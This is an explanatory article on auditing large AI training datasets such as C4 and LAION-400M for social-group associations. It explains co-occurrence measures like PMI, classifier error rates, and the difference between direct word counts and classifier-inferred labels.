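# Auditing Training Datasets for Social Associations: Direct Counts and Classifier-Inferred Labels

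## Training datasets, social associations and how they are counted

An audit of a training dataset examines the text and images an AI model learns from to find which social groups appear in them and what content appears alongside those groups. For example, an audit might check whether captions about crime accompany pictures of men more often than pictures of women, or whether web pages that mention old people are mostly about illness. A *social association* is a tendency for a group to appear with some content more or less often than expected by chance or from some other baseline. Some audits directly count what is stored in the dataset, such as words, web addresses and image files. Others use a trained model to label each item ("toxic", "woman", "sexual content") and count the labels. Labels can cover more than words can, because a photograph usually contains no word for the person in it,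 but the labelling model's mistakes enter the count.

### The datasets

Most of the data in large public audits comes from Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. Its archive exceeds 10 petabytes and grows by roughly one crawl a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) announced a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content.

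Common Crawl's archive covers a small and lopsided part of the web. Baack (2024) points out in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for Mozilla, that the crawler favours sites that many others link to, so it is less likely to reach pages from digitally marginalised communities. English dominates, and some large sites block the crawler. Common Crawl also deliberately keeps hate speech in the archive so that researchers can study it. Developers of language models therefore train on filtered versions of the archive.

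C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is one of those versions. Google researchers made it from the April 2019 crawl and trained their T5 language models on it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the filters. They drop lines that have fewer than three words or no closing punctuation mark. They drop whole pages that have fewer than five sentences, "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, or any word on a list of obscene words. They also drop pages that a language detector gives less than a 99% probability of being English. The English part of the crawl had 1.1 billion documents (a document is the text from one web address) and 1.4 trillion tokens, which are roughly words and punctuation marks. C4 has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens.

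The LAION-400M dataset contains about 413 million image-text pairs. To build it, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (*LAION-400M*, 2021) collected images from Common Crawl that had alt text, the caption a web page stores with an image. They removed very short captions, very small files and duplicates. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each image matched its text, and dropped pairs that scored below 0.3, a cut-off they chose by inspecting examples. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the LAION family, which includes the later LAION-5B with 5.85 billion pairs, is still the most common open choice for this type of work.

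LAION distributes links and metadata, and each user downloads the images from the web. Because links stop working over time, auditors who download in different years get slightly different datasets. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used a copy from September 2022 that had recovered 375.7 million image-text pairs, 90.7% of the original.

Nobody can read collections of this size. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 3,500 years to read C4. Answering one question about each image in LAION-400M, at five seconds an image, would take about 280 people a working year. Even automatic analysis can require too much computing power. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) looked for hate speech and sexual content in a crawl of 2.6 billion pages, but their hardware limited them to a random 1% of its files,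 or 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. Web data also comes without labels that an auditor could count. As Dodge and colleagues note, it is often impossible to establish even who wrote a web page.

### What an audit asks, and why

Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023), in *SoUnD Framework*, organise audits around three questions: who is in the data, what is in the data, and how the two are associated. "Who" covers pronouns, words that name social groups, and faces or bodies in pictures. "What" covers topics, sexual or violent material, and the places the data came from. Answering the third question requires answering the first two. It often matters most, because a dataset can mention a group often but mainly in connection with disease or pornography. In C4, Díaz and colleagues found "dementia", "alzheimer" and "frail" among the words most associated with "elderly".

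One reason to care about these associations is *representational harm*, which means portraying a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, as distinct from denying its members a job or a loan. For example, Dodge and colleagues counted the words that carry positive or negative sentiment in C4 paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" or "Arab", and found that 73.2% of those words were positive near "Jewish", compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The other reason is that a model may learn the association and reproduce it. Girrbach and colleagues could predict 60–70% of the gender bias in two kinds of image model from co-occurrences in the training data.

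Luccioni and Viviano doubt that developers should want models to learn from everything in web data, though they grant that one can argue it only mirrors society. They add that it reflects society unevenly, because heavy internet users are disproportionately young, English-speaking and from rich countries. The objection that some associations are innocent seems harder to dismiss. For example, "elderly" and "dementia" appear together in a great many medical articles, and medical literature is the top topic that Díaz and colleagues report for "elderly" in C4. The size of an association therefore does not settle whether it does harm, and someone has to read the text to find out.

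### Co-occurrence, PMI and relative change

Two things *co-occur* when both appear in the same unit of data. The auditor chooses the unit, which can be a whole document, a paragraph (as in the sentiment count above), a window of a few words, or an image with its caption. If the unit is a document, a long page that mentions elderly voters at the top and a frail economy at the bottom counts the same as a page about frail elderly patients.

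Raw co-occurrence counts mislead, since common words co-occur with everything. *Pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, corrects for this. It comes from information theory, and an early application to pairs of words is Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. PMI is the logarithm of how often two things occur together divided by how often they would if they were independent:

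$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\ln\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Take an invented dataset of 1,000,000 documents. "Elderly" occurs in 1,000 of them, "frail" in 2,000, and both words in 100. If the words had nothing to do with each other, one document in 500 would contain "frail", and so would one in 500 of the "elderly" documents, which makes 2. The actual number is 100. The ratio is 50, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is about 3.9. (Some authors take logarithms to base 2, which would give about 5.6, so PMI values from different audits are comparable only if the base is the same.)

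A PMI of zero means that the two words appear together exactly as often as expected by chance. A positive PMI means they appear together more often than that, and a negative PMI means less often. If only one document had contained both words, the ratio would have been 0.5 and the PMI about −0.7. A positive PMI does not necessarily indicate prejudice. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) gives "female" and "pregnant" as an example of a pair that should have a high PMI.

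Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, point out that the ratio inside the PMI logarithm is how many times as common a word is alongside a group term as it is overall. In the invented dataset, 10% of the documents with "elderly" contain "frail", against 0.2% of all documents, so the ratio is 50. To compare two groups, they subtract one PMI from the other. On English Wikipedia, with a window of ten words, the difference for "nurse" between female words ("she", "woman", "daughter") and male words was 1.32. Undoing the logarithm gives 3.7, so "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one.

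PMI can be misleading for rare words, because a ratio of 50 gives the same PMI whether it is based on a hundred documents or one. Valentini and colleagues provide an approximate margin of error for the difference in PMI between two groups, which depends mostly on the number of co-occurrences. With 100 co-occurrences for each group, the 95% interval allows the ratio between the groups to be off by a factor of about 1.3 in either direction. With one for each group, the factor is about 16. The uncertainty is even larger for web data, where a text copied onto fifty sites adds fifty co-occurrences but hardly any new evidence.

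*Relative change* makes much the same comparison using shares. The auditor divides a group's share among items with some content by its share in a baseline, then subtracts one. If a group makes up 10% of the people in a dataset and 20% of the people in images whose captions mention crime, the relative change is +1.0, a doubling. A share of 5% in those images would give −0.5, a halving. Girrbach and colleagues applied this measure to LAION-400M with a list of 63 crime words and found that men's share was 57% above the baseline.

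When the baseline is the whole dataset, relative change is the ratio inside the PMI minus one, so +57% corresponds to a PMI of about 0.45. Relative change is easier to read than PMI, but its maximum depends on the size of the group. A group that makes up half the baseline can at most double, a relative change of +1.0, while a group that makes up 2% could reach +49. A small group with a large relative change may therefore still account for few of the items.

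### What a classifier does

LAION-400M has no field that records whether a picture shows a man, so Girrbach and colleagues needed a *classifier*, a model that sorts items into categories, to get the +57%. Developers train a classifier on examples with the right answers attached, called *training labels*, adjusting it until its answers mostly match them. It can then sort items that nobody has labelled. To train their gender classifier, Girrbach and colleagues had three existing AI models label three million image regions that showed people. They selected 100,000 of these regions, nearly all of which the three models had agreed on, and trained the classifier on 80% of them.

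A classifier typically produces a *score*, such as 0.83 for "hateful", and someone has to choose the *threshold*, the score at which the label counts. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more genuine cases. Girrbach and colleagues set a low threshold of 0.25 for detecting people in images because they preferred some false detections to missed people.

Developers check a classifier by comparing its labels with *reference labels*, usually human judgements, on items it did not train on. For a yes-or-no category the comparison has four possible outcomes, and the table that holds them is a *confusion matrix*. Here is an invented one for a million documents, of which 10,000 are hateful according to the reference labels:

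| | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier flags it** | 8,000 (true positives) | 19,800 (false positives) |
| **Classifier passes it** | 2,000 (false negatives) | 970,200 (true negatives) |

*Sensitivity* is the share of hateful documents that the classifier flags, here 8,000 of 10,000, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags, here 19,800 of 990,000, or 2%. *Accuracy* is the share of all documents that it gets right, here 97.8%. Accuracy is close to useless for rare content, though it is the figure developers most like to quote. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on these documents, and most of the documents flagged by the classifier in the table (19,800 of 27,800) are harmless.

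Measured accuracy also depends on where the reference labels come from. The gender classifier of Girrbach and colleagues reached 97.2% on test images from the same selection of 100,000, where the three labelling models had supplied the reference labels and most of the hard cases had already dropped out. It reached 95% and 90% on two datasets annotated by other researchers. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that annotation errors partly explain the 90% figure, which is plausible because reference labels can also be wrong.

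Luccioni and Viviano used a word list and two classifiers to look for hate speech in the same sample of Common Crawl. The word list flagged 6.38% of pages, and the classifiers flagged 5.24% and 4.02%. The word-list figure also depends on a rule, since it includes only pages with at least three matches. Counting pages with at least one match would have raised it to 17.78%. But the rule can be stated in one line, and a reader can check any page against it.

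A count of the pages containing a given word depends only on the files and the counting rule, so anyone who repeats it gets the same number. When the count is of pages that a classifier labels hateful, it also depends on the classifier, and can change with the training labels, the model or the threshold even if the pages stay the same.

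## How auditors tell direct analyses from inferred ones

Luccioni and Viviano's hate speech figures look alike whether they come from a word list or a classifier. Auditors using the SoUnD framework make this difference explicit by recording whether each analysis they plan depends on a model's output. Díaz and colleagues at Google Research released the framework in 2023 and presented it at an AI ethics conference in 2024. It lists analyses, each with a short form covering the task, analysis object, effort, dependencies, output and action to take.

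The *analysis object* field records whether an analysis runs on the data directly, such as the words of a text, or on something a classifier inferred, such as a document's topic or the age of a person in a picture. Díaz and colleagues make this distinction because an analysis that depends on a predictive model is open to that model's biases. Suppose a topic classifier tends to label any page about old people as medical. An audit that used it would find that the web mostly discusses old people as patients, whether or not that was true. Counting how often "dementia" appears near "elderly" avoids the classifier's bias, though it can mislead in other ways.

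Commonly used classifiers have such biases. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, tested Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, on 448,000 news-site comments that people had already rated. The classifier was 92% accurate, but it wrongly labelled comments as toxic more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. The correlation was weak (0.12), but an auditor who counted Perspective's labels would still tend to overstate how often those identities appear with toxic language.

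The companion field, *dependencies*, lists what the auditor needs besides the dataset. For a pronoun count, that is a list of pronouns. For toxicity, it is a classifier, and Díaz and colleagues suggest Perspective. The field names a type of tool but no version, which makes it less useful. Díaz and colleagues also leave out the details of the classifiers in their own example audits, so a reader learns that the audit of C4 used a topic classifier but cannot look up its error rate. Some entries are also incomplete. The entry for perceived social identity and sexual imagery lists only a classifier for sexual content, although a second model has to infer the identity. An auditor who relied on that entry would check the errors of only one of the two models that affect the result. Five other associations have the same gap.

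The *effort* field can also mislead, because it covers only time and cost, which Díaz and colleagues estimate from tools built mainly for English and Western data. Sorting people in images by perceived identity counts as low effort, even though the same document warns that published audits have found important limitations in the classifiers that do it.

### Which analyses are direct

The full list has 30 analyses. Eighteen look at people or content separately, and twelve look at associations between the two.

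| Analysis object | People or content separately | Associations |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Identity terms; pronouns; slurs and other hateful terms | Identity terms with the words that occur most often alongside them |
| Metadata | Top source websites; geography; publication date | None |
| Inferred text signals | Toxicity; topic; dialect | Identity terms with toxicity; identity terms with topic |
| Inferred image signals, in some associations combined with text | Presence of people; perceived social identity, such as gender; sexual imagery; violent imagery; hateful symbols | Perceived identity with objects, sexual imagery, violent imagery, hateful symbols or caption words; identity terms with sexual or violent imagery |
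| Inferred image and text signals together | None | Perceived identity with toxicity of the text; perceived identity with its topic |
| Text or inferred text signals | Personal data; language | None |
| Text or image | Duplicates; overlap with other datasets | None |

Nine of the 30 analyses are direct, two could be either, and 19 need an inferred signal. Associations need one most often, in 11 of 12 cases, because an association relates two things and the result is inferred if a model labels either of them. Girrbach and colleagues' result on men and crime words, for example, is inferred even though only the gender came from a classifier.

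Only two analyses on the list, the searches for duplicates and for overlap with other datasets, use image files directly. A program can find exact copies by comparing files, without identifying what they show. Learning anything else about a picture, even whether there is a person in it, requires a model. The same question can therefore require a direct analysis in one dataset and an inferred one in another. For example, an auditor can study gender in text with a word list but needs a classifier to study it in photographs.

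Díaz and colleagues list some analyses that lacked adequate tools. They include hateful symbols although they knew of no reliable way to detect them automatically, and they rate dialect as high effort because no classifier covered dialects comprehensively.

### A working test

An analysis is inferred if retraining or replacing a model would change the resulting number while the dataset stayed the same. This test is more practical than relying on the names in the table, which do not settle every case because a metadata column can contain a model's predictions.

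RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from web text, shows how large the change can be. Its creators used Perspective's scores, which run from 0 to 1, to choose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. They then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation, and published the scores in 2020. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) describe sending the same text to Perspective again in February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, and the number of full sentences in the top quarter of the scale had fallen from 25,000 to 5,228. Someone who compared a dataset scored in 2020 with another scored in 2023 could easily have concluded that the second was less toxic when only the scoring had changed.

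Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain changes of this size. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a change log, so researchers could not request an earlier version. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, after which no version will be available. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, mostly built for toxicity research, but these scores will not help an auditor who scored a web dataset such as C4 and kept only the averages.

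Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new projects use open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, and record the version used. This makes an inferred number repeatable but not direct, because a different model would still produce a different number and someone has to find out which is closer to the truth.

The condition that the dataset stays the same matters because models often help to build datasets. C4 was filtered with a language detector and LAION-400M with CLIP, and filtering with other models would have given both datasets different contents. A count of the words in C4 is still direct, since it describes the text used to train a language model on C4. This is also true of machine-written text. Dodge and colleagues found that C4 includes foreign patents that Google had machine-translated into English. Those translations are now part of the training data, and counting their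 words involves no further guess about what they mean.

### Hard cases

**Webref entities.** Díaz and colleagues counted gender terms in C4 using what they call "ICA webref entities", each of which stands for a range of related terms. They file the count under text and list its dependencies as "none". They do not explain the phrase "ICA webref entities", but Google's software documentation describes a service called WebRef that mainly outputs a list of entities found in a document, with confidence scores. Each entity has an identifier in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and concepts. This looks like *entity linking*, in which a program matches a piece of text to the database entry it refers to, for example by working out whether "Jordan" means the country or the basketball player.

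If this is the same service, the count belongs under inferred text signals. WebRef calculates its confidence from all the mentions of an entity, giving more weight to those in titles and headings, and according to Google it can attach an entity to a page that never explicitly mentions it. A new version of the scoring could therefore change how many documents count as mentioning "woman". Entity linkers also make mistakes. *Learning Entity Linking Features for Emerging Entities* (2022) puts the precision of one large set of automatic entity labels for web pages at around 80–85%, so perhaps one label in six was wrong, though ordinary words such as "woman" are presumably easier to link than names. It is also uncertain whether this is the same service, because Google's *Class EntityAnnotation* expands "ICA" as "Image Content Annotation", which would be an unexpected label in an analysis of text.

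Of the twelve associations in the framework's list, only the one between identity terms and the words around them is direct, and only if the auditor finds the identity terms by matching words. If the auditor used an entity linker instead, all twelve would be inferred.

Díaz and colleagues list language as both a text signal and an inferred text signal, but their analysis depends on a language classifier, so it is inferred. The detector used for C4 returned a probability, and a different detector would have placed some short or mixed-language pages on the other side of the 99% cutoff. A direct alternative is to count the characters from each alphabet. A program can establish that a page is mostly in Cyrillic by looking up each character in a table, though this does not distinguish Russian from Bulgarian.

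An analysis of personal data can mix direct and inferred counts because the category covers different kinds of information. Email addresses have a fixed form, so a short written pattern will find most of them. Names don't, and words like "Grace" and "Will" are names in some sentences and ordinary words in others, so finding names usually takes a trained model. An auditor can report the email count as direct and the name count as inferred, but a single total for all personal data is inferred.

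**Country.** Many web addresses end in a country code, such as .uk, .de or .gh (Ghana), and an auditor can count these endings without a model. Addresses ending in .com don't indicate a country, so Dodge and colleagues looked up where each site's server was, using a database that matches internet addresses to countries. The lookup uses no trained model, so the count is direct, but companies revise these databases and the auditor should note the date. The count describes only where the servers are. A Nigerian newspaper that rents space in an American data centre counts as American, and an auditor who concludes that its writers are American too is guessing. If the auditor had a model guess the country from the writing, the analysis would be inferred.

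Publication dates have a similar weakness. Díaz and colleagues list them as metadata that needs no other resource, but Dodge and colleagues found that the real date of a web page is often impossible to obtain. They instead used the date the Internet Archive first indexed the page, which can be many months after it was written, so a direct count of these dates is an exact count of indexing dates, not publication dates.

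A tag that comes with a dataset can still be inferred. LAION-400M has a column called NSFW ("not safe for work"), with the values "UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" and "NSFW", stored beside each image's web address, width and height. Unlike the width, which no model produced, the NSFW values are CLIP's guesses, though an auditor could easily treat them as metadata. LAION chose to accept more false positives in order to miss fewer sexual images, and another model or a different trade-off would have produced different tags. Everyone who counts the saved tags will still get the same result (Schuhmann and colleagues report that less than 1% of images are tagged NSFW), so repeatability is a poor guide to whether a number is direct.

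**Sentiment word lists.** *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) combines a list of words, each scored for how positive or negative it is, with five rules about grammar and emphasis, such as one that reverses a positive word's score when "not" comes before it. Paid online workers provided the scores. VADER has no trained model to replace, so its output is direct by the working test, even though it is a judgement ("positive") that looks just like a classifier's.

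Other sentiment lists fail the test because their scores are a model's output, like LAION's tags. To compare the words near "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4, Dodge and colleagues averaged lists that Hamilton and other researchers had published in 2016. Instead of asking people to score every word, those researchers started from a few words known to be positive or negative and used an algorithm to spread the scores to words used in similar contexts. The resulting lists are as easy to apply as VADER's, so auditors need to find out how a word list was made before they fill in the form.

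### The objection that a word list is a classifier

VADER is also a reason to doubt that word-list analyses are direct. A word list sorts documents into those that match and those that do not, as a classifier does. It produces false positives and false negatives, and an auditor can measure its sensitivity against human judgements in the same way. O'Connor calls VADER a "rule-based classifier" in the university course *Advanced Topics in Natural Language Processing*. TeBlunthuis and colleagues, who study how classifier errors damage research findings, state that their arguments also apply to word lists. Changing the list changes the number, as changing the model does, so it is not obvious why this should count against an analysis only when it uses a model.

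Errors in a word list can create a false association, and can distort results about as badly as a heavily biased classifier. For example, an auditor might count the word "black" to find text about Black people. Suppose it appears in 10,000 documents, of which 2,000 also contain "dress", a share of 20%. But 6,000 of the documents use "black" only as the colour of an object, and 1,900 of those contain "dress". Of the remaining 4,000 documents, which are about people, only 100 contain "dress". The true share is therefore 2.5%, and the word list makes it look eight times as large.

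The objection is right that direct analyses can contain errors. They differ from inferred ones in how much an auditor can do about an error. In the example, printing the phrases around "black" would expose the problem in minutes. The auditor could then change the rule to match "Black people", "Black woman" and similar phrases, run it again and publish both versions. A reader who disagreed with the new rule could try another.

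Researchers could show that Perspective flagged African-American English too often, but as Hartmann and colleagues point out, nobody outside Jigsaw could establish whether the cause was the people who labelled the training data, the instructions they received or the text they saw. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which the published documentation did not mention. An auditor who sent it whole web pages would have measured the toxicity of only their opening lines.

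This is a difference of degree. Anyone can read a list of six pronouns, but few people will read thousands of words with a decimal score beside each. An open-weight classifier falls between a word list and Perspective, because auditors can rerun it exactly but can't see why it flagged a page. Keeping word lists under "direct", as Díaz and colleagues do, seems reasonable if the auditor publishes the list and the matching rule and checks a sample of the matches by hand.

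A rule that everyone can read may still measure the wrong thing. Díaz and colleagues give the example of Hispanic surnames, which are common in both Latin America and the Philippines. A list of them would be clear but would do little to show which of the two cultures a text comes from. Lists also go out of date. A list of disability terms written today would probably differ from one written thirty years ago.

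Díaz and colleagues counted "he", "she" and their other forms in C4, but gave no figure for nonbinary pronouns because they had no reliable way to tell singular "they" from plural "they". They expect the number to be very low. Checking that would require a model that could tell the two uses apart, which would make the analysis inferred rather than direct.

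## Counting words, sources and images directly

To count mentions of a social group in text directly, an auditor writes an identity term list of words that represent the group and runs a program that finds them in the dataset. The auditor can report the totals or also examine which words occur near the matches. Most errors come from the choice of words and the rules for matching and ranking, which published audits don't always state.

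### Building and matching a term list

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) set six requirements for a word on such a list. It must be a label for the group or its members, correctly spelled, and exclusive to that group. It cannot be a stereotype (some published lists count "nurse" as a word for women), a personal name, or a compound such as "male developer", which a program might count twice. They checked a widely used list of 222 pairs of gender words against these requirements, and 51 pairs failed.

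They then had GPT-4.1 suggest new lists for gender, age and religion. One member of the team reviewed the suggestions, removing "monk" from the Buddhist list because it was ambiguous and "European" from the Christian list. Strict rules miss real mentions, though, since a page about a monk in Kyoto may contain no other word on the Buddhist list.

Auditors often search with *regular expressions*, patterns that cover several forms of a word. Dodge and colleagues used 22 of them to find mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion in C4. One pattern matches both "woman" and "women". But the patterns for Black people and straight people also match phrases like "black coffee" and "straight line".

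A search also needs a rule for where a word begins and ends. A plain search for "African" also returns "African-American". In another part of their audit, Dodge and colleagues accepted a word only if it had a space on each side. This made the search easy to run on a large dataset, but it missed every "Jewish" followed by a comma or a full stop.

The length of the word list matters less once it includes the most common words. Görge and colleagues added gender words one at a time, most frequent first, and measured the balance between male and female words in 50 million tokens of web pages, news and Wikipedia. After 30 words the result barely changed. With the full list, about 72% of the matches were male. A few very common words supply most of the matches, so including one poorly chosen common word can distort the result more than leaving out fifty rare ones.

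This is true of totals, but an auditor looking for stereotyped sentences needs the rare words too. Görge and colleagues point out that their search would miss a stereotype that refers to women only by an insult, or one that mentions a woman in one sentence and says in the next that "they" are bad drivers.

### Pronouns and old-age words in C4

Díaz and colleagues report just under 50 million female pronouns in C4 and about 80 million male ones, so roughly 62% were male. They probably did not count every gendered pronoun. C4 has 156 billion tokens, so 130 million pronouns would be one in every 1,200 tokens, or about one every four pages of a novel. Most of C4 is not fiction, but a full count should still be several times higher.

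A shortcut may explain the low figure. Díaz and colleagues mention that "for simplicity" they calculated the 20 tokens with the highest TF-IDF in each document, and they do not specify which of their counts used only those tokens. *TF-IDF* (term frequency–inverse document frequency) measures how characteristic a word is of a document. In its basic form it multiplies the number of times the word *w* occurs in document *d* by the logarithm of how rare the word is in the dataset:

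$$\mathrm{TFIDF}(w,d)=\mathrm{tf}(w,d)\times\ln\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(w)}$$

Here *N* is the number of documents and df(*w*) is the number that contain the word. In an invented dataset of 1,000,000 documents, 200,000 contain "she" and 1,000 contain "dementia". If a page uses "she" eight times and "dementia" four times, "she" scores 8 × ln 5, or about 12.9, and "dementia" scores 4 × ln 1,000, or about 27.6. A word that occurs in every document scores zero however often the page repeats it.

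Pronouns are common, so they would reach the top 20 mainly on pages that use them heavily, such as short stories and celebrity profiles. If Díaz and colleagues counted only top-20 tokens, the ratio of 80 to 50 compares pages of that kind and leaves out a news report that uses "he" twice. They may instead have counted documents containing a pronoun, in which case about one C4 document in five would contain a male pronoun. Male pronouns are more common on any of these readings, but it is unclear what the 62% is a share of.

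The same doubt affects a finding about age. Díaz and colleagues report that old-age terms occur 110,000 times in C4, or about once in every 3,300 documents, and conclude that older people have low representation. If terms were counted only when they were among a document's top 20 tokens, many documents could mention old people in passing without adding to the total. The figure does not support the conclusion until it is clear whether the count was restricted in this way.

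The words that appear near these terms are more informative, and they vary greatly by term. "Ageing" occurs with "wrinkles", "collagen" and "elasticity", and "elderly" with "dementia" and "frail". "Old age" occurs with "degeneration" and also with "ripe", presumably from the phrase "a ripe old age". An auditor who searched only for "ageing" might therefore overestimate how much of the web's discussion of old people is about skin.

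### How the ranking changes the list

Thousands of words occur near any identity term, so auditors have to rank them and report the top few. PMI is unreliable for rare words, which can crowd the top of the list, so auditors usually set a minimum number of co-occurrences.

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, required at least three co-occurrences. They examined the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, a training dataset of short sentences that paid workers wrote in response to photo captions. The top words for "woman" included "mascara" and "knits", while those for male terms included "wrestling", "poker" and "suits". GPT-4 and two other language models, given the same instructions, wrote versions of the dataset that contained similar stereotypes. Three is a low minimum because, by the approximation that Valentini and colleagues give, three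 co-occurrences with each of two groups leave the ratio between them uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. The overall pattern of the list is therefore better evidence than any single word.

Rankings by TF-IDF can have the opposite problem of filling up with common words. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, and used TF-IDF to compare words for religion and age. The words that most distinguished "old" from "young" included "just", "new" and "like", along with "ve" and "don", which look like fragments of "I've" and "don't". The differences were tiny, at most 0.002 on scores of around 0.02. People use these words when they chat about old cars and old houses, or say how many years old something is. The words for "young" were more informative and included "children", "women" and "school", probably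 because "young" usually describes people.

The results for religion were stranger. "Dating" scored 0.212 for "jewish" and 0.192 for "christian", but 0.009 for "atheist". "God" scored three times as high for "atheist" as for "christian". Dating sites with pages for "Jewish singles" and "Christian dating" probably account for much of the high "dating" scores, and repeated pages may have raised them further. FineWeb's developers removed near-duplicate pages within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stayed online for years can appear in the dataset many times. The scores describe the training text correctly, but they are weak evidence of how people write about Jews or Christians outside advertising.

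### The same paragraphs with different sentiment lists

The comparison of "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4 shows how much a result can change when only the word list changes. Dodge and colleagues asked 294,000 questions of a question-answering model built on T5, which had been trained on C4. One question asked whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. Of 15 ethnicities, the model favoured "Jewish" most and put "Arab" second from last. "African" came last, but they did not use it because a simple search would also find "African-American". They avoided "Black" because it has common meanings unrelated to ethnicity.

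This is why Dodge and colleagues chose "Jewish" and "Arab" for their count of sentiment words in C4. Using algorithm-scored word lists, they found a gap of 7.5 percentage points in favour of "Jewish". The gap fell to 2.0 points with VADER's human-scored list and 1.4 with a short list they compiled by hand. They consider the algorithm-scored lists the most robust, and all three counts agree on the direction. But the two counts that are direct throughout, with no algorithm-scored words, find a gap about a quarter as large or smaller, so most of the 7.5-point gap depends on the choice of word list.

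The gap also varied by website. It was 4.5 points in C4's *New York Times* articles but nearly absent in its Al Jazeera articles, where 42.5% of sentiment words near "Jewish" and 42.8% of those near "Arab" were positive. The "Jewish" figure is based on only about 1,600 words, which gives a margin of error of at least 2.4 points, so a small gap could still exist. Dodge and colleagues note that they have not shown the text caused the model's preference.

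### Newer audits and search tools

Recent audits of open datasets still count gendered words, but a total can explain little by itself. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examined the 2.1 million example requests and responses used to teach OLMo 3, an open language model, to follow instructions. Female nouns and pronouns were 7.7% more frequent than male ones. But when a classifier labeled the gender of people in 15 occupations, it labeled most of the occupations mainly male. Both results can be true because a dataset can mention women more often overall while still showing mostly men in most occupations.

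Gadhia and colleagues also had the model write stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not specify. Training on this dataset multiplied by 2.3 the odds that the model made the worker a woman. A surplus of 7.7% seems too small to explain that increase, and the occupation labels skew in the opposite direction.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) describes a search of 102,727 Common Crawl documents for gender terms and for words such as "Nigerian". After dropping ambiguous and rare terms, the researchers had 70,925 sentences for gender but only 9,975 for 17 world regions, an average of fewer than 600 per region. To include people whom a text names without describing, they used a program that recognises names and looked up each person's gender and country of birth in Wikidata, a public database. This part of the analysis relies on inferred labels and covers only people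 well known enough to have an entry.

Two tools have made direct counts much easier. WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?") is an open-source platform that runs the same analyses on different text datasets. Infini-gram is an index that auditors can use to look up how often an exact phrase occurs. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports phrase counts from infini-gram for two public training datasets, the Pile (383 billion tokens) and version 1.7 of Dolma (2.6 trillion tokens).

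Exact search treats differences in capitalization and apostrophe style as different text, so the researchers searched for each phrase with and without a capital letter, and with straight and curly apostrophes, and added the results. They also caution that Dolma 1.7 only approximates the training data of OLMo 2, the model they were studying, so the counts are estimates for that model's data.

### Websites and countries

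The sources of a dataset's text can be counted directly from web addresses. Dodge and colleagues found that the largest source in C4, measured in tokens, is Google's patent site. Wikipedia, several newspapers and some scientific publishers are also in the top 25. This list has little overlap with the 25 most visited websites. Patents are long, so the patent site would probably rank lower if the count had used pages instead of tokens.

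Sources can help explain an association. If "elderly" and "frail" occur together mostly on medical journal sites, that suggests a different problem than if they occur together mostly on news sites. But a web address rarely identifies a social group. A blogging platform hosts millions of writers at one address, and a newspaper's address does not indicate whom its articles are about.

Country endings in web addresses are even less reliable. Many sites use .com instead, so the share of text from .in or .ke understates how much comes from India or Kenya, and the error is larger for countries where more sites use .com. Some endings also indicate the wrong place. C4's top 25 sites include a file-sharing system with a .io address, an ending that officially belongs to the British Indian Ocean Territory, which has no permanent civilian population.

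Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 C4 pages were hosted and found that 51.3% were in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many, or about 27 pages, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Some of the shortage must come from sites that rent servers abroad, but the count doesn't show how much.

### Image files

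Much less can be counted directly in images. The most useful direct analysis is a search for duplicates. A program computes a short code, called a *hash*, from each file's contents, and files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Resizing a picture or saving it again changes the hash completely, so this search finds only exact copies.

A *perceptual hash* describes roughly what a picture looks like. One simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right, which gives 64 ones and zeros. Two pictures whose codes differ in only a few places are probably copies. The auditor has to decide how many differences to allow, since too low a limit will miss cropped copies and too high a limit will match unrelated pictures of objects on a white background. The result is direct because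 this method uses no trained model, though some newer methods for finding copies do.

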